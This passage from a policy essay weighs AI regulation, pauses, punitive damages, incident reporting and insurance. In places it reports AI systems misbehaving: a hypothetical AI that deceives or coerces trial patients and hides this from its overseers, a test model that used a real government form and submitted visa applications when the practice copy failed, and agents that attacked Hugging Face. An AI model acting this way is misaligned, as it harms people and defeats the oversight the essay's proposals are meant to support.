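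Even badly aimed caution might help by slowing AI down and giving researchers more time to make it safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated the benefit of such a delay in the LessWrong discussion of *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), an essay by Tabarrok, a blogger who opposes government control of AI. Kokotajlo considered a one-year pause around the time companies reach *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do as wide a range of tasks as a person. He guessed that the pause would raise the chance of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points and provide about half the benefit of a ten-year pause.

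Another participant, Matthew Barnett, pointed out that delay has a downside. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year. If AGI could quickly prevent nearly all of those deaths, a year's delay would mean about 56 million more deaths. For someone who cares only about people alive today, a year's pause would then be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk of human extinction by at least 0.7 percentage points. Kokotajlo accepted that threshold. Barnett thought a pause might exceed it but was sceptical about how it would make AI safer. He put the total risk at not much more than 10%, so he found it hard to believe that any one measure could lower it by ten points. The threshold would be lower if AGI took decades to cure most diseases, or if we also counted future generations.

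Kokotajlo had in mind a pause in development at a particular moment, and blame-driven caution would produce one only by luck. Companies that fear blame mostly hold back products, and they do so whenever a scandal happens to break. AI Impacts is very uncertain how much limits on deployment would slow the development of dangerous systems. A company that sells less has less money for training, but it could also keep training stronger models and release them later. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 did stop some training, but they lasted two weeks or less, except for one large run that stayed on hold.

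Caution might also help by teaching people habits they later apply to larger dangers. Engineers used to getting independent approval before a risky test, and to stopping when it goes wrong, could do the same when the danger is a catastrophe. AI Impacts suggests considering review boards for AI like those for medical research. It also thinks the world would be much safer if people considered it as villainous to build AI in defiance of the rules as to build a nuclear reactor without permission. Such a norm could protect us whatever the motive for the rules.

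However, people who carry over a habit of review may also carry over its blind spots. Ethics boards had learned to protect trial volunteers, which probably made them too reluctant in 2020 to allow trials that could have saved thousands of other people. 1a3orn's *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* cites the same boards as a warning of how safety rules can misdirect effort.

### How rules could raise the risk

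1a3orn makes the case through four short stories. In one, Alice works on an AI company's safety team and worries that a new model has undiscovered dangerous abilities. Her manager orders her to work only on the model's trouble recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings, because the regulator won't approve the model otherwise. He agrees that the problem hardly matters, but tells her not to put that in an email.

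Fear of blame can draw attention away from catastrophic risks. A regulator can more easily explain to the public why it blocked a model that fails to recognise some people's faces than why it let a company neglect that problem to search for a danger that might not exist. If staff time is limited, work on visible but minor faults leaves less time for preventing a catastrophe.

In another story, the government rations computing power. It rejects a team that wants to study what happens inside AI models but approves defence companies such as Lockheed Martin, which have long dealt with officials and know how to fill in the forms. The other two stories concern who ends up building AI. In one, the United States shuts down its AI companies after a frightening film, and less careful researchers abroad catch up within one to four years. In the other, a licensing law eliminates free, downloadable models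 and leaves a few corporations with enormous power.

1a3orn says the stories illustrate patterns and are not predictions, and that some contradict each other. The stories show how rules could backfire, but give little reason to think any particular rule will.

Tabarrok argues more generally that governments will ignore existential risk because most of the harm would fall outside any one country's borders and after its next election, as he thinks they have largely ignored climate change. He also expects them to keep racing to build military AI while restricting civilian uses, as they did with nuclear technology, and to protect mostly small, well-organised groups. At a Senate hearing on AI in 2023, senators asked about royalties for local news media and for the country singer Garth Brooks. Senator Richard Blumenthal also quoted Sam Altman's warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's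 existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs.

Tabarrok's main precedent is the National Environmental Policy Act, which the American environmental movement won around 1970. By his account, it now has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, so a law meant to protect the environment makes it harder to replace fossil fuels.

Events since 2024 support Tabarrok's argument best on military AI. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and the US Defense Department punished Anthropic for refusing to drop limits on autonomous weapons. In October 2026 a White House task force put one of the department's under secretaries in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report incidents, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The process may turn out well,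 but the department also wants more capable AI for itself.

Tabarrok was too pessimistic when he wrote that no government would even consider rules against AI acting on its own against human interests. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that cover models evading human control, and members of Congress have proposed letting the government block dangerous models. But the state laws are weak and none of the main federal proposals has passed, so he may still be right about what governments will actually do.

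In the comments on Tabarrok's essay, David Mathers objected that a government can restrict companies while spending heavily on military AI, so the "amount of government" can't be measured on a single scale. If companies do most of the basic research, slowing them also slows the military. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic suggests that the armed forces depend on commercial models, at least for now. Another commenter, tlevin, pointed out that one environmental law that backfired proves little when others, such as the bans on CFCs and leaded petrol, did a great deal of good.

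Tabarrok also argues that companies take better account of the future than politicians do. A retiring farmer won't exhaust the soil, because buyers would then pay less for the farm. But this incentive works only when the damage lowers the price of something the owner wants to sell. A farmer who poisons the neighbours' water could still get a good price, unless someone makes him pay for the damage.

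### Whether targeted rules are better than none

Kokotajlo replied that people who want AI regulation already know it often goes wrong. They want to try anyway because they think the world is in even more danger without it. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, distrusts arguments of this form. He argued that people who think everything is doomed may be wrong, in which case drastic action could ruin a future that would otherwise have gone well. Governments might be worse than companies at making AI safe, or might use AI to set up a totalitarian state.

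Kokotajlo compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. An operation that cures most patients but kills 15% of them makes sense for someone with an 80% chance of dying without it, but not for someone with a 10% chance. Ngo similarly argued that people who put the risk from AI at 10% may have good reason to oppose rules that people who put it above 80% consider essential.

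But Kokotajlo was not defending caution in general. He said that if he had a megaphone, he would not use it to call for more regulation of AI. At a minimum, he wanted companies to tell the public what their unreleased systems can do, so that nobody could build AGI in secret, and to publish their reasons for expecting those systems to behave as intended. His most ambitious proposal was to move all AGI research into a single United Nations project, whose member countries would vote on each major training run.

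He and the policy analyst Dean Ball disagreed about SB 1047 but later agreed on a modest version of these ideas. FAI's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) sets out their proposal, which includes publishing safety cases and protecting employees who report extreme risks.

These rules are meant to prevent catastrophe, so Kokotajlo's reply does not support the LessWrong commenter's conjecture about blame. Kokotajlo and Tabarrok both expect undirected public fear to produce bad rules. They disagree about whether anyone can get good rules through a legislature without bad ones passing too. Tabarrok thinks that campaigners who warn about AI help everyone who wants to restrict it for other reasons. Another commenter, Mjreard, answered that the other groups will lobby anyway, so if the campaigners don't take part, the resulting law will leave out the best ideas.

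In August 2026 Kokotajlo told Lawfare that a transparency law would matter but would leave companies racing each other. He wanted governments to delay *superintelligence*, AI that is better than the best humans at everything, and faster and cheaper too. He also thought the United States should probably restrict its own companies before reaching an agreement with China, because doing so would make an agreement more likely. If he is right, a rule that at first covers only some projects could eventually help bring the rest under restrictions.

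People who favour targeted rules still disagree about when to accept an imperfect one. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, finds it puzzling that writers who call for laws against AI catastrophes so often oppose the actual bills. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, would avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building the government's ability to regulate it competently later. Their approach should mean that legislators write fewer rules in a panic, but it works less well if the need for regulation becomes clear only when it is too late.

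### Making people answerable for near misses

Nobody would be left to assign blame after human extinction, so the main remedy is to hold people responsible for near misses, when courts can still hear lawsuits and companies can still pay damages.

#### Punitive damages

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough honestly, so it deceives or coerces people and hides this from the humans in charge. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million.

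A system willing to deceive people might instead have waited for a chance to do something much worse. Suppose the court decides that using it carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Weil would have the developer pay this as punitive damages, so each patient would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000. In general, he would give each victim

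*N* × (victim's harm / total harm) × (victim's elasticity / average elasticity)

where *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for, here $2 billion. The elasticities direct more of the money to victims whose injuries are closely related to the catastrophe. In the example all the patients have the same injury and the same elasticity, so each gets a hundredth of *N*. A company that made small accidents rarer without reducing *N* would save on ordinary damages but not on punitive ones.

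The one exception is a company that eliminates the small accidents altogether. With no victims, nobody can sue, so the company pays nothing for the $2 billion risk. Weil told AXRP he worries about companies preventing every harm they could be sued for without solving the underlying danger.

The damages also have to make up for dangerous systems that give no warning. If only one dangerous system in ten causes a near miss, a company that would owe $2 billion after a near miss expects to pay only $200 million per system. Courts would have to award $20 billion to deter it properly, but Weil understands that insurance policies currently cover at most about $10 billion.

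The sums for extinction are larger still. If we value each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected cost of $80 billion, even without counting future generations. A start-up could not pay that, though the largest AI companies might be able to.

American law is a further obstacle. Victims usually have to prove a developer was negligent, but Weil would make developers of dangerous systems liable even if they had been careful. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. In 2003 the Supreme Court also suggested that they should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages, but in Weil's example they are 200 times as large. He thinks courts are unlikely to make such changes, though legislatures could.

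*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that small harms with the right connection to a catastrophe may be hard to find, and that a jury's award gives developers only a vague idea of what to fix. Weil replies that juries need only be roughly right on average, because what matters is that companies expect to pay for the risks they take. He points out that regulators have to estimate the same risks before the system has had a failure they could learn from.

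Large damages give companies a strong reason to conceal near misses. In Weil's example, the developer could quietly offer each patient $1 million, ten times what they lost, and spend $100 million to avoid a bill of just over $2 billion. If it had only a 20% chance of being caught, the penalty for concealment would have to be about $9.6 billion to make disclosure cheaper. With an 80% chance, $2.4 billion would be enough. Protecting employees who speak up would therefore complement Weil's proposal by making concealment easier to detect.

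Punitive damages don't further deter companies that are too small to pay them. A start-up with $5 million would go bankrupt from the ordinary damages alone, so adding $2 billion in punitive damages would not make it more careful.

#### Reporting near misses

A duty to report near misses tackles concealment more directly and can include incidents that hurt nobody. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Hoefer explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but found the real one online when the copy failed to load. The department did not process the applications, so nobody had an injury to sue over. But it is useful to know that a model may switch to the real system when the practice one fails, because the next system might control something more dangerous.

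Anthropic itself reported that episode to the government. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of other recent incidents from independent researchers, hacked companies and government evaluators. Existing laws contribute little to disclosure, and Californian officials said that even the attack on Hugging Face fell below their threshold for mandatory reporting. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies still decided what to report, when and how.

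Some companies may not know about their own incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, other developers quickly found similar incidents of their own that nobody had discovered or disclosed. A company has less reason to look for such incidents if each one it finds could lead to a lawsuit.

Aviation deals with this by protecting people who report their mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, unless it involves a crime or an accident.

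Pilots who report a near miss get leniency, whereas under Weil's approach an AI developer who reported one would have to pay. Legislators could combine the two approaches by letting victims sue over an incident but not use the company's own report as evidence. They could also make the penalty for concealing an incident much heavier than the penalty for the incident itself.

Small companies can afford to report, because writing a report costs little. It is harder to get reports from developers and users whom the rules don't cover. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A criminal who ran such a worm would not report it, and the model's developer might never find out. A reporting system would therefore also need reports from victims.

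#### Compulsory insurance

Weil would require insurance to deal with companies that are too small to pay for the harm they cause. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and set the amount of cover its developer needs. The developer could release the model only if an insurer sold it a policy it could afford, or if it had enough money to cover the risk itself. A start-up with few assets would therefore have to persuade an insurer, which would lose money if the model caused harm.

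This could favour the largest companies, as in 1a3orn's story about licences, because they can most easily pay premiums or insure themselves. Basing the cover on a model's abilities rather than the company's size would reduce the problem, since a small company with a harmless model would need very little.

Insurers could also make concealment harder by inspecting a developer before selling it a policy and refusing to pay if it had lied. But a developer that hides its near misses will look safer and pay less, and the insurer may not discover the truth until after a disaster. Even if developers are honest, an insurer that relies on past claims might lower its premiums when it ought to raise them, if incidents become rarer while the worst possible loss grows.

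Insurers' losses are capped as well. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $10 billion has no financial reason to care whether a disaster causes $10 billion or $10 trillion in damage. It will try to prevent every disaster large enough to cost it $10 billion, but this reduces existential risk only to the extent that the same precautions also work against existential catastrophes.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government insure AI risks that private companies cannot, and charge developers a fee based on the risk. Governments already back insurance against terrorism and nuclear accidents. Developers would pay before anything went wrong, so unlike punitive damages, the fee could discourage them from taking risks that give no warning. A small company that could not afford the fee could not go ahead.

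The fee would be hard to set. Weil opposes a tax on risky AI systems because nobody can yet measure how dangerous a system is before it fails, and the same objection applies to the fee. Developers would also have a reason to conceal bad test results. An official who fears blame would tend to set the fee too low, because companies would complain at once if it were too high.

These remedies do little to make governments' own projects safer. Weil points out that people generally cannot sue a government unless it consents, and that officials respond more to political pressure than to financial penalties. Armed forces can also keep their near misses secret. If the fifth project in the example belonged to a foreign army, neither damages nor insurance would reduce its 2% risk.
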